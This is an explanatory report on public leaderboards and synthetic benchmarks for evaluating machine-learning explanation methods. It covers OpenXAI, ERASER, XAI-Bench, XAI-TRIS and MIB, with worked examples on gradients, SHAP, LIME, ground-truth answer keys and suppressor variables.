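# Public leaderboards for explanation methods in machine learning

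## What leaderboards for explanation methods compare

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model, usually with one input, and describes what the model's output depends on. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explainer might return a list of the applicant's details with a number beside each. Researchers have published many of these methods, and they often give different explanations for the same model and applicant. A public leaderboard for explanation methods is an attempt to compare them on equal terms. Its organisers fix the data, models and scoring rules, use them to test every method, and publish the scores.

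The demand for such comparisons comes from practice. Of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 84% reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work. People in that position have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023). The research literature was not much help to them, because the inventors of a new method choose which metrics to test it with and sometimes propose their own. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, blame this habit for making explainers hard to compare.

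### Basic terms

Most explainers on these boards produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its influence on one prediction. A feature is one item of the input, such as the income on a loan application. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) write an explainer as a function g(x, f) = w, where f is the model, x is the input and w is a list of weights, one per feature.

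Work on language models has added explanations of what happens inside the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph and a circuit as part of that graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, which pass information between words, and the edges represent the flow of information from one component to another.

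Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) insist on this distinction in *ERASER* because a model can produce a justification that reads well but cites evidence the model never relied on. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Naretto and colleagues also want repeated runs on the same input to give the same explanation, which explainers that draw random samples may not provide. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explainer is good, because one that returned the same numbers for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless.

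### Six attribution methods and one loan

Six attribution methods come up throughout this report. Four use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, so they need access to the model's internals.

Vanilla gradient returns the rate at which the model's output changes with each feature at the given input. A large number means a small change in the feature would change the output a lot.

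Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, so a feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, however large its gradient.

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and averages the gradients. Averaging reduces the effect of sharp changes in the gradient between nearby points.

Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline input (often all zeros or, for pictures, a black image) to the actual input, accumulating gradients. In its usual form, it then multiplies each feature's accumulated gradient by the feature's change from its baseline value.

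The other two methods only need to query the model. LIME generates random variations of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

SHAP approximates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Each feature's share is its average effect on the prediction when it is added to each possible group of other features. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features, so SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

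An invented loan decision shows how two of these can differ. A bank's model computes a score of 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt − 2 × missed payments, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and the bank lends when the score is above zero. An applicant earns $50,000, owes $90,000 and has never missed a payment. Her score is 2.0 − 4.5 − 0 = −2.5, so the bank refuses her.

| Feature | Value | Vanilla gradient | Gradient times input |
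|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Debt | 9 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Vanilla gradient ranks missed payments first, although the applicant has none. Gradient times input assigns them zero and attributes the refusal to debt. Both columns are correct about the model. The first shows how fast her score would fall if she began missing payments, and the second shows how much each item added to or took from her score. The applicant probably wants the second, while an auditor checking the model's sensitivities may well want the first. The gradient also depends on the units. If debt were measured in single dollars, its gradient would be ten thousand times smaller, but its gradient times input would still be −4.5.

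The same split can arise within one method. Computing Shapley values requires a rule for handling features that are absent from a group, and Liu and colleagues describe two. One treats the absent features as independent of the rest, which keeps the explanation faithful to the model. The other follows the correlations in the data and can assign importance to features the model does not use. They recommend the first for explaining a refused loan.

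### Why explainers are harder to rank than classifiers

The organiser of an image-classification leaderboard can score each classifier by counting how often it gives a test photograph the right label, such as "cat". Predictions don't come with a correct explanation to check against. Even in the loan example, where the model is a sum of three terms that anyone can read, there are two defensible explanations. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, which is why people want explainers for it.

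When people mark the correct explanation by hand, they mark the evidence that would convince them, which may differ from what the model used. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring how important each word was to the same model on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The methods included LIME and attention, the weighting of words that the network itself computes. Attention agreed more closely with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.244 to LIME's 0.208. But when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring words, the model's confidence in its prediction fell by an average of 0.213 for LIME and only 0.036 for attention, hardly more than the 0.029 for words deleted at random. A leaderboard's ranking of the two methods would therefore depend on which measure it used.

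Knowing how the data were generated does not help much either. Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues (2022) point out in *OpenXAI* that when features are correlated, a model can predict accurately from features that played no part in producing the labels. An explainer that correctly reported the model's use of those features would then score lower when compared with the "true" explanation of the data.

Leaderboards therefore measure proxies for the missing answer. Some test methods on cases where the answer follows from how the data or model was built. Others change the input, as in the word-deletion test, and observe the effect on the output. Liu and colleagues believe that humans should judge explanations, ideally through human studies, and they offer automatic metrics for the development work before those studies.

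### One entry through OpenXAI

OpenXAI, an open-source framework from a team based mainly at Harvard, supplies everything needed to get from a raw dataset to a published score. Its current paper covers seven real datasets, all tables in which each row is a person. Three concern credit (German Credit, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit), two concern health (Pima-Indians Diabetes and the Framingham Heart Study), and the other two are Adult Income and COMPAS, a set of criminal records. An eighth dataset is synthetic. Each dataset has two models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a small neural network, for a total of sixteen. The models are pre-trained, with fixed, published weights, and every explainer must explain them. The explainers are the six above plus a baseline that assigns importance at random, which provides a floor for the scores.

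Eight of the eleven metrics measure faithfulness and three measure stability. The figure twenty-two also appears in places because an earlier count included eleven further comparisons, which check whether a faithfulness or stability score differs between groups of people, such as men and women.

Suppose the entry is LIME and the dataset is HELOC. HELOC contains 9,871 homeowners' applications for a line of credit, each with 23 features, and the task is to predict whether the applicant will repay within two years. The software rescales the features to a common range. It also sets aside a random 20% of the rows for testing, unless a dataset comes with its own train-test split.

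The logistic regression for HELOC correctly predicts about 72.35% of the test rows, and the neural network 73.92%. The models' mistakes do not count against LIME, because it has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

The explainer receives the model and one applicant's data and returns 23 numbers. OpenXAI runs LIME with its default settings, which generate 1,000 random variations for every applicant. Someone adding a new method would put its code in a single function here and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

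The software then applies a metric, such as the prediction gap on important features (PGI). To compute PGI, it adds a little random noise to the features that LIME ranked highest and records how much the predicted probability changes. The explanation is scored as more faithful if the change is larger. A companion metric, PGU, adds noise to the other features instead, so a smaller change is better.

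"Ranked highest" needs a cut-off, and the choice could favour one explainer over another. OpenXAI avoids choosing by computing the metric at every cut-off and taking the area under the resulting curve. It then averages over the first 1,000 people in the test set. (German Credit contains only 1,000 people in total, so its test set has to be smaller than that, although the caption to its stability results gives 1,000 there as well.)

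The result is one row in a table. Agarwal and colleagues report these values, among others, for the logistic regression on HELOC. They treat the model's coefficients as the ground-truth explanation, so feature agreement is the overlap between the explainer's top features and the features with the largest coefficients.

| Explainer | Feature agreement (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
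|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random baseline | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

SHAP, one of the most popular explainers, scores only a little above chance. The loan example suggests why. A logistic regression's coefficients are slopes, and its gradient is those coefficients multiplied by a common factor, so vanilla gradient is almost certain to score 1.000. Integrated Gradients also scores 1.000 because OpenXAI runs it without the final multiplication, which leaves an average of slopes. SHAP and gradient times input instead divide up the prediction among the features, so they score lower against an answer key made of slopes. PGI probably also rewards slope-based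 explanations, since noise of a given size changes the output most where the slope is steepest. This table alone is not good evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model.

LIME's rank also depends on the metric. It ties for first place on PGI but does much worse on stability, which is scored on two logarithmic measures where lower is better. Averaged across the datasets for logistic regression, LIME's stability scores are roughly 10 to 15, in the same range as the random baseline's. Integrated Gradients does best, with scores of 1.95 and 1.86.

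### From ERASER to MIB

Leaderboards for explanation methods covered text before they covered tabular data. In November 2019 DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets in which people had marked the snippets, or rationales, that support each answer. They were inspired by GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks that had driven fast progress in language understanding. They wrote that they would provide a "leaderboard", in quotation marks, but that it was better thought of as a "results board" because they did not want to privilege any single metric. They also made the test sets public, partly because they thought the choice of metrics was still unsettled.

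XAI-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, followed in 2021. It consists of synthetic datasets and a software library for running explainers on them. Users can vary the correlation between features and see which explainers perform worse. It let users run their own comparisons but had no public ranking.

OpenXAI appeared in 2022, and the first version of its abstract claimed "the first ever public XAI leaderboards" (XAI is short for explainable AI). Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with ERASER, which had announced a leaderboard more than two years earlier and had already published a table comparing gradients, attention and LIME on the same models, with a random baseline. However, the ERASER paper promises its leaderboard in the future tense, so it does not establish when the leaderboard opened. Much of what ERASER compares is also whole systems that both make and justify predictions, whereas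 OpenXAI keeps the model fixed and varies only the explanation method. A narrower claim to the first public leaderboard for feature attribution methods on fixed models might well hold. The current abstract no longer includes the broader phrase. When OpenXAI was presented at a conference, its first release handled only tabular data, with text and images to follow, and the seven real datasets in the current paper are still all tabular.

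In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced leaderboards for methods that explain the internal workings of language models, as part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). One leaderboard compares methods that find circuits, and the other compares featurizers, functions that re-express a network's internal activations as units that may match concepts. ERASER had published its test data, but Mueller and colleagues use a private test set to measure the state of the art. Later that year, a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop invited outside teams to compete on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and a fourth entered two featurizers. The organisers have kept the leaderboard open to new submissions.

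## Synthetic data with a known answer

One way to test explainers against a correct answer is to use synthetic data. A program called a data generator draws rows of features at random and labels each row by a rule its author wrote, so the author knows which features decide the label. OpenXAI's synthetic dataset and all the data in XAI-Bench are generated this way.

A generator for scoring explainers has to supply features, labels and a ground-truth explanation, which the benchmark treats as the correct answer. But a model trained on the data may not follow the labelling rule, and benchmark designers have handled this in different ways. Liu and colleagues compute Shapley values from the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues designed SynthGauss, the generator in OpenXAI, to produce data on which an accurate model would have to follow the labelling rule. In *XAI-TRIS*, a set of image benchmarks,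 Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) deliberately score explainers against the data rather than the trained model.

### Exact Shapley values in XAI-Bench

Computing exact Shapley values requires a conditional expectation for every possible group of features. This is the model's average output when the features in the group keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among similar people.

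Researchers can rarely compute the correct answer accurately from real data. To find the average output for people who earn exactly $50,000 and owe exactly $90,000, they would need many such people in the dataset, and each feature added to the group leaves fewer of them. There are also many groups of features to consider, since HELOC's 23 features form more than eight million.

A known distribution solves the first problem. Liu and colleagues' main example is the multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several features. It has a mean μ for each feature and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of features varies together. Call the features with unknown values block 1 and the features with known values x₂ block 2. The unknown features then follow a new Gaussian:

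- mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (x₂ − μ₂)
- covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

The XAI-Bench paper prints a plus sign in the covariance, but the standard formula has a minus, because learning some of a Gaussian's values cannot make the others less certain. The software can draw any number of samples from this distribution, run the model on them and average the outputs. The distribution is exact, but the average for a neural network still has some sampling error, which shrinks with more samples. The library has similar formulas for mixtures of Gaussians and for multinomial features, which are counts that add up to a fixed total.

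With D features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is then

v_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] × ( E[f | S and i known] − E[f | S known] )

where S runs over every group that leaves out i. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features join in random order.

A two-feature case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model's output is income, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and income and savings have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant is one standard deviation above the mean on both.

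| Known features | Model's average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 1 |
| Savings | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 |

Income adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, for an average of 0.6. Savings adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, for an average of 0.4. So savings gets 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The other rule treats absent features as independent of the known ones, and would give income 1 and savings 0. XAI-Bench implements both rules, and its users have to decide which answer they consider correct.

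The benchmark's GT-Shapley score is the correlation between an explainer's weights and these computed Shapley values. Liu and colleagues tested a neural network on data with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that allows for dependent features, scored 0.930, SHAP 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random weights 0.004. A method called breakDown, which greedily picks the features with the greatest effect on the output, scored −0.127. The choice of answer key matters to these results, because SHAPR was designed to approximate the same values and breakDown has a different aim. Liu and colleagues recommend GT-Shapley for comparing methods that aim to approximate Shapley values.

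The labels come from a separate formula that adds up a function of each feature. In the linear version, the weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first feature has no influence. In a piecewise linear version, the order of the weights reverses when the features sum to zero or less. Other versions use step functions, or a mixture of absolute values, cosines and exponentials. The formula shapes what the model learns, but GT-Shapley scores the explainer against the model, not the formula.

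Liu and colleagues also turn real datasets into synthetic ones. Their wine dataset has 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating for each wine. They rescale the measurements, compute the covariance matrix and draw artificial wines from a Gaussian with that covariance. A nearest-neighbour model then rates each artificial wine using the most similar real wines. They compared the artificial data with the real data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It averaged 0.20 for the measurements and was 0.23 for the ratings. A forest-fire dataset gave a slightly closer match, at 0.17 and 0.15. They also trained models on the real and the artificial wines, and found that explanations of the two sets of models were similar on the same real test wines.

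They call this a good fit, but a Gaussian can only copy the means and pairwise correlations of the original. The artificial version loses any long tail in a real measurement, and any relationship between two measurements that holds only above some threshold. On the artificial wines, SHAPR, SHAP, LIME and MAPLE (a method that combines local models with examples) ranked in the same order on GT-Shapley as on the invented data.

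### Clusters and masks in SynthGauss

SynthGauss gives different correct explanations to different parts of the data. By default, it has 20 features and K = 10 clusters, and it works as follows:

1. Place the cluster centres far apart. The first centre has the value 6 on feature 1 and zero on every other feature, the second has 6 on feature 2 and zero elsewhere, and so on.
2. For each cluster, draw a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones. Each feature has a 25% chance of a one, so about five of the 20 features count in any given cluster.
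3. For each cluster, draw a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature.
4. For each row, pick a cluster at random and draw the features from a Gaussian around its centre. The covariance matrix is the identity, so within a cluster the features have a variance of one and are independent.
5. Multiply each feature by its weight and its mask, add up the results to get z, and convert z to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
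6. Set the label to 1 if the probability is above the median for the whole dataset and to 0 otherwise. This makes the two classes equal in size.

The mask is the ground-truth explanation for every row in the cluster, and the weights put the unmasked features in order.

Suppose a cluster with three features is centred on (6, 0, 0). Its mask is (0, 1, 1), its weights are (0.9, 0.8, −0.5), and the median probability is 0.5.

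| Row | z | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6.3, 1.0, −0.4) | 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (5.5, −0.5, 1.2) | 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.5 × 1.2 = −1.0 | 0.27 | 0 |

The correct explanation for both rows is feature 2, then feature 3. Feature 1 had the largest weight, but the mask removed it, so an explainer that ranked it first would score lower.

### A correct explanation marked wrong

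Agarwal and colleagues built SynthGauss in response to an objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). As Agarwal and colleagues present it, a model is not guaranteed to follow the ground-truth explanation of its training data, and the risk that it won't grows as the labelling rule becomes more complex. The 2021 paper concerns graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of linked nodes such as molecules or social networks. Its code runs experiments on three graph datasets, called infection, community and saturation.

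OpenXAI gives an example with four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model trained on this data may rely on C and D. If it does, an explainer that correctly reports C and D scores zero against the answer key, while one that wrongly reports A and B gets a perfect score.

Checking the model's accuracy would not reliably reveal the problem. Suppose the label is 1 whenever A + B is above zero, all four features follow bell curves, and each pair has a correlation of 0.99. A model that predicted 1 whenever C + D was above zero would still get about 95% of the labels right, or about 86% if the correlation were 0.9. Training might not produce such a model, because A and B predict slightly better and a simple model with plenty of data would tend to learn to use them. But a benchmark that scores explainers against A and B relies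 on the model having done so.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the objection and adds that, for some existing graph datasets, a trivial baseline such as picking a random node or edge can recover the "correct" explanation. A high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that the explainer is good, even if the model's reasoning did match the answer key.

Agarwal and colleagues also raise this objection against XAI-Bench. It applies to any benchmark that uses its labelling rule as the answer key, but it doesn't fit GT-Shapley well, because those values are computed from the trained model's outputs. If the model relied on C and D, the Shapley values would give them credit. XAI-Bench can still give credit to features the model never uses, like savings in the example above, because of its rule for absent features, which users can change.

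Some researchers avoid the gap between data and model altogether by writing the model by hand.

### What Theorem 1 covers

Agarwal and colleagues back SynthGauss with a proof. Their Theorem 1 concerns datasets that meet three conditions, which the appendix defines:

- Feature independence: P(a_i | a_j) = P(a_i) for every pair of different features, so knowing one feature tells you nothing about another.
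- Well-separated neighbourhoods: rows in different clusters are much further apart than rows in the same cluster.
- A unique explanation for each cluster: the labels in cluster k depend on a subset of the features, and the weights put that subset in a clear order.

The claim is that, under these conditions, the most accurate model will follow the ground-truth explanation in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model used the wrong features in some cluster, or the right ones in the wrong order, one could construct a more accurate model that used the right features in the right order, which is impossible.

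The proof includes no derivation of its claim that the second model would be more accurate. The claim is doubtful because accuracy depends only on how many labels are correct, and two models can give the same labels while weighting the features differently. Suppose the mask in the three-feature cluster had been (1, 1, 1). Feature 1 has a value of about 6 and a weight of 0.9, so it would add about 5.4 to every row's z. The other two features could almost never cancel that out, so nearly every row would get the label 1. A model could then ignore features 2 and 3 throughout this cluster and lose almost no accuracy.

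SynthGauss data don't strictly meet the first two conditions either. The features are independent within a cluster, but not across the dataset. A row with a 6 on feature 1 almost certainly belongs to the first cluster, so its value on feature 2 will be near zero, whereas about one row in ten across the whole dataset has a value near 6 on feature 2. With 20 features, two rows from the same cluster are typically about 6.3 apart, and two rows from different clusters about 10.6. That is hardly "much further", although the centres are far enough apart for a good classifier to separate the clusters with very few mistakes.

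A more serious difficulty is that one model handles all the clusters, so it must identify a row's cluster before applying the right rule. The masks don't account for this step. Suppose the example has a second cluster, centred on (0, 6, 0), with the mask (1, 0, 1) and the weights (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4). An ideal classifier would find the nearest centre and use that cluster's rule. It gives the row (6.3, 1.0, −0.4) the label 1. If feature 1 is set to zero, the row is 5.0 from the second centre and 6.1 from the first, so the classifier switches to the second rule. That gives z = 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16, a probability of 0.46 and the label 0. Changing feature 1 therefore reverses the prediction, even though the first cluster's mask marks that feature as irrelevant.

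Whether an explainer has this problem depends on how far it moves the input. Vanilla gradient measures the effect of tiny changes only. These leave the row in its own cluster, where the ideal classifier's output does not depend on feature 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often compare the row with a distant reference point, such as all zeros, and can cross into another cluster. They may correctly show that the model uses feature 1, but a benchmark that scored them against the mask would penalise them for it, which is the error SynthGauss was meant to prevent.

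The trained models also don't meet the theorem's condition. The main text of the OpenXAI paper extends the guarantee to "any accurate model", but Theorem 1 covers only the most accurate one. The labels contain no random noise, so a classifier that had learned all the rules could score close to 100%. OpenXAI's neural network reaches 90.32% on the synthetic data and its logistic regression 81.76%, so the theorem applies to neither. The logistic regression could not represent ten different masks anyway, because it has only one weight per feature for the whole dataset.

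None of this affects OpenXAI's published faithfulness scores, because they compare explanations with the logistic regression's coefficients, on the synthetic dataset as well as the real ones. The gradient methods that match those coefficients perfectly could not have matched the masks, since a logistic regression's gradient ranks the features in the same order for every row. For the neural network, the published tables contain only perturbation and stability scores. The problems with Theorem 1 would matter to someone who used the masks for their intended purpose of scoring explanations of a network.

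### Suppressor variables

Correlated features can cause problems even when the model has learned exactly what it should. Suppose a model has to tell light objects from dark ones in photographs. The object contributes a signal s, which is +1 or −1. The lighting n varies between photographs and brightens the object and the wall behind it equally. A pixel on the object records x₁ = s + n, and a pixel on the wall records x₂ = n.

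The wall pixel alone carries no information about the object. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right. The wall pixel is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the label but improves prediction by letting the model remove noise from another feature.

Here are some ways of scoring the two pixels for a light object (s = 1), assuming that light and dark objects are equally common:

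| Score | Object pixel | Wall pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, when n = 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Gradient times input, when n = 30 | 31 | −30 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The gradient assigns the pixels equal importance. Gradient times input gives the wall a larger score as the light gets brighter, even though the prediction stays at 1. Clark and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wilming and others in the same group that many popular explainers can assign arbitrarily high importance to a suppressor in a two-feature linear example.

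They regard this as an error. They count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, or if the designer built one in. They also cite a 2022 study by Wilming and others, in which methods based on "activation patterns" gave the best explanations of linear models. These methods look at how each feature varies with the model's output, as in the last row of the table. This gives them an advantage when the answer key consists of features associated with the label.

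It is debatable whether the wall pixel is unimportant. Painting the wall black would change the model's output, so an explainer that reported the model's dependence on the pixel would be faithful. Clark and colleagues ask where the evidence about the label is, which is a more useful question for some users. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a scan will probably take it for a sign of disease, and would be misled if the model was only using the patch to correct for brightness. An engineer who wants to know what could break the model needs to know that it depends on the wall. Faber and colleagues objected to benchmarks that penalise a correct description of the model, and a benchmark built on Clark and colleagues' requirement does this deliberately.

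### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark and colleagues at Germany's national metrology institute and the Technical University of Berlin built XAI-TRIS to test explainers on non-linear problems with suppressors. Each image is a grey square of 64 × 64 pixels containing one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. The benchmark has four tasks and 40,000 images per dataset.

| Task | What separates the two classes |
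|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied into the background |
| Translation and rotation | A thinner T or L anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes appear in every image. In one class they are both added to or both subtracted from the background, and in the other class one is added and one subtracted |

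Each task has three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. The second is the same noise, heavily smoothed so that nearby pixels vary together. This smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside the shape shares noise with pixels inside it, and a model can use the outside pixel to remove noise from the inside ones. The third consists of photographs from ImageNet, a large image database.

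The answer key is the set of pixels that the shape covers. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both possible positions, because an empty corner is as informative as a full one. For a single shape made of 8 × 8-pixel blocks, the key covers 256 of the image's 4,096 pixels, plus a margin where the software blurs the edges.

The XOR task shows how much depends on the designer's judgement. A pixel in the T is equally likely to be lighter or darker in both classes, so it has no association with the label on its own and helps only in combination with the L. Similarly, the wall pixel helped only in combination with the object. The T counts as important and the wall does not because Clark and colleagues also require that the designer built the association in, a test nobody can apply to a real photograph.

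Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and counted a model as having solved a task if it reached 80% accuracy on test images. They then ran sixteen explainers, generally with their default settings, and four baselines that never look at the model. Two baselines are edge detectors, one is random noise and one is based on the image itself.

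They measure performance in three ways. If the answer key contains k pixels, precision is the share of the k top-ranked pixels that belong to it. The earth mover's distance measures how much importance would have to move, and how far, to match the correct pixels, so a near miss is penalized less than a distant one. Importance mass accuracy is the share of total importance that falls on correct pixels. An explainer that spread its importance evenly over an image with one 256-pixel shape would score about 6% on this last measure, and one that put all its importance on a single correct pixel would score 100%.

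Importance mass accuracy deliberately doesn't penalise omissions. Clark and colleagues accept that a model might need only part of the T, in which case an explanation that highlights only that part is just as correct. This answers part of Faber and colleagues' objection, because the metric allows for a model that uses fewer pixels than the key contains, but not for one that uses pixels outside the key.

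Popular explanation methods often failed to do significantly better than random noise or edge detection, and they gave importance to pixels with no statistical relationship to the label. Explanations could also differ greatly between architectures trained on the same problem.

Tying with an edge detector is a bad result for anyone who uses heat maps to locate the evidence, since an edge detector produces the same map whatever the model does. The tie is weaker evidence that explainers misdescribe models, because a low score on smoothed backgrounds can also mean that the model really did use the surrounding pixels. The white-noise images help to separate the two possibilities. They contain no suppressors, so a low score on them can't be explained that way. Differences between architectures are also ambiguous, since two networks can solve the same problem in different ways, and faithful explanations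 of them would differ.

Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses XAI-TRIS together with a set of brain scans containing artificial lesions, which have more irregular shapes and appear against real anatomical variation. It tunes each explainer's settings on separate validation images before the final test, whereas Clark and colleagues mostly kept the defaults, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

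### Independent features or realistic ones

Fully independent features would remove most of these difficulties. A model could not use C as a substitute for A if C carried no information about A, and a pixel could not be a suppressor if it shared no noise with its neighbours. An accurate model would then use the same features that decide the label, so people who disagree about the purpose of explanations could still agree on the answer key.

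Using independent features hides some of the failures a benchmark should reveal. In XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.99 and measured each explainer's faithfulness. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between the explainer's weights and the change in output when each feature is replaced by values predicted from the other features. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9, so a leaderboard would have shown little difference between them. When the features were almost perfectly correlated, LIME's score fell by as much as 90%, while MAPLE's stayed fairly steady on two of the non-linear datasets.

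Part of that fall may come from the metric. When features are almost perfectly correlated, the others predict a missing feature so well that replacing it barely changes the output, even if the model gives it a large weight. An explainer that reported the weight correctly could then score badly. Users would still want to know that faithfulness falls when features are correlated, because real features are rarely independent. People with high incomes tend to have larger mortgages, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

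Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realistic data and an available ground truth, and say there is "almost certainly a gap" between their datasets and real ones. The size of this gap varies between generators. The artificial wines keep the correlations of the real ones but not the shapes of their distributions. XAI-TRIS uses real photographs, but only as backgrounds for shapes that no real classifier has to find. Two4Two generates artificial pictures for experiments with human participants.

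A generator's most useful feature may be that its designer can change the correlation and leave everything else alone. Liu and colleagues recommend testing a new explainer at several levels of correlation to see whether it fails and at what level it starts to. For a particular application, they suggest converting the user's own data, as they did with the wine data. SynthGauss also lets users replace the identity matrix with any covariance matrix, but they would then lose the independence within clusters that its guarantee depends on.

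## Models whose reasoning is known in advance

If a leaderboard fixed only the data, each entrant could explain a different model. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, as the example with A, B, C and D showed, so two scores might differ only because the models do. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) call this variation among models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. They cite it as a reason for building their own models for *XAI-Units*, a benchmark from Imperial College London.

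OpenXAI's results show how much the choice of model matters. On the Framingham heart data, its logistic regression and neural network are almost equally accurate, at 80.19% and 80.87%. Agarwal and colleagues report these PGI scores for the two models (higher is better):

| Explainer | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Gradient times input | 0.029 | 0.079 |
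| SHAP | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.042 | 0.089 |

Gradient times input falls about a quarter of the way from the random baseline to vanilla gradient on the logistic regression, and about three-quarters of the way on the network. An entrant who could choose the model could therefore pick the one that made their method look better.

Even retraining the same network can change the result. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network from five random starting points on pictures in which certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds. On average, Integrated Gradients assigned 53% of the importance to the shape, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Some networks had probably learned to use the background more than others. Their accuracy also varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result would vary among equally accurate networks.

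Publishing one set of weights, as OpenXAI does, makes the comparison fair, but nobody can find the correct explanation by inspecting a network with two layers of 100 units. Benchmark designers have instead used models simple enough to understand by inspection, set a network's weights by hand, or trained a network to carry out a computation they chose beforehand.

### Coefficients as the answer key

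OpenXAI takes the simple model and uses a logistic regression's coefficients as the answer key. The model's gradient is proportional to those coefficients, as the HELOC example showed. If the score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and the predicted probability is p, the gradient for feature i is

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × w_i

For any dataset and applicant, the factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so vanilla gradient is guaranteed to rank first on the benchmark.

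Suppose the weights are (3, 1), the input is (0.1, 2) and there is no constant term. The score is then 0.3 + 2 = 2.3.

| Explanation of the score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3 | 1 |
| Vanilla gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 2 |
| SHAP, if the features are independent with mean zero | 0.3 | 2 |

In a linear score with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its mean, so SHAP agrees with gradient times input here. As in the loan example, the gradient measures sensitivity, while SHAP and gradient times input divide up the score. Nearly all of the 2.3 came from feature 2, but an explanation that attributes it to feature 2 is scored as wrong if the answer key consists of the coefficients.

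On HELOC, SHAP and gradient times input both scored close to chance on feature agreement. They also had the same rank correlation with the coefficients, 0.291, which suggests that they gave much the same explanation. On the Pima diabetes data, both had a rank correlation of −0.047, so they agreed with the coefficients no better than chance.

OpenXAI's ranking depends on its choice of ground truth. Feature agreement measures overlap, so swapping the explanation and the ground truth doesn't change the score. If OpenXAI had used each coefficient times the feature's value as the ground truth, gradient times input would have scored 1.000 on HELOC and vanilla gradient 0.205, the reverse of their published scores.

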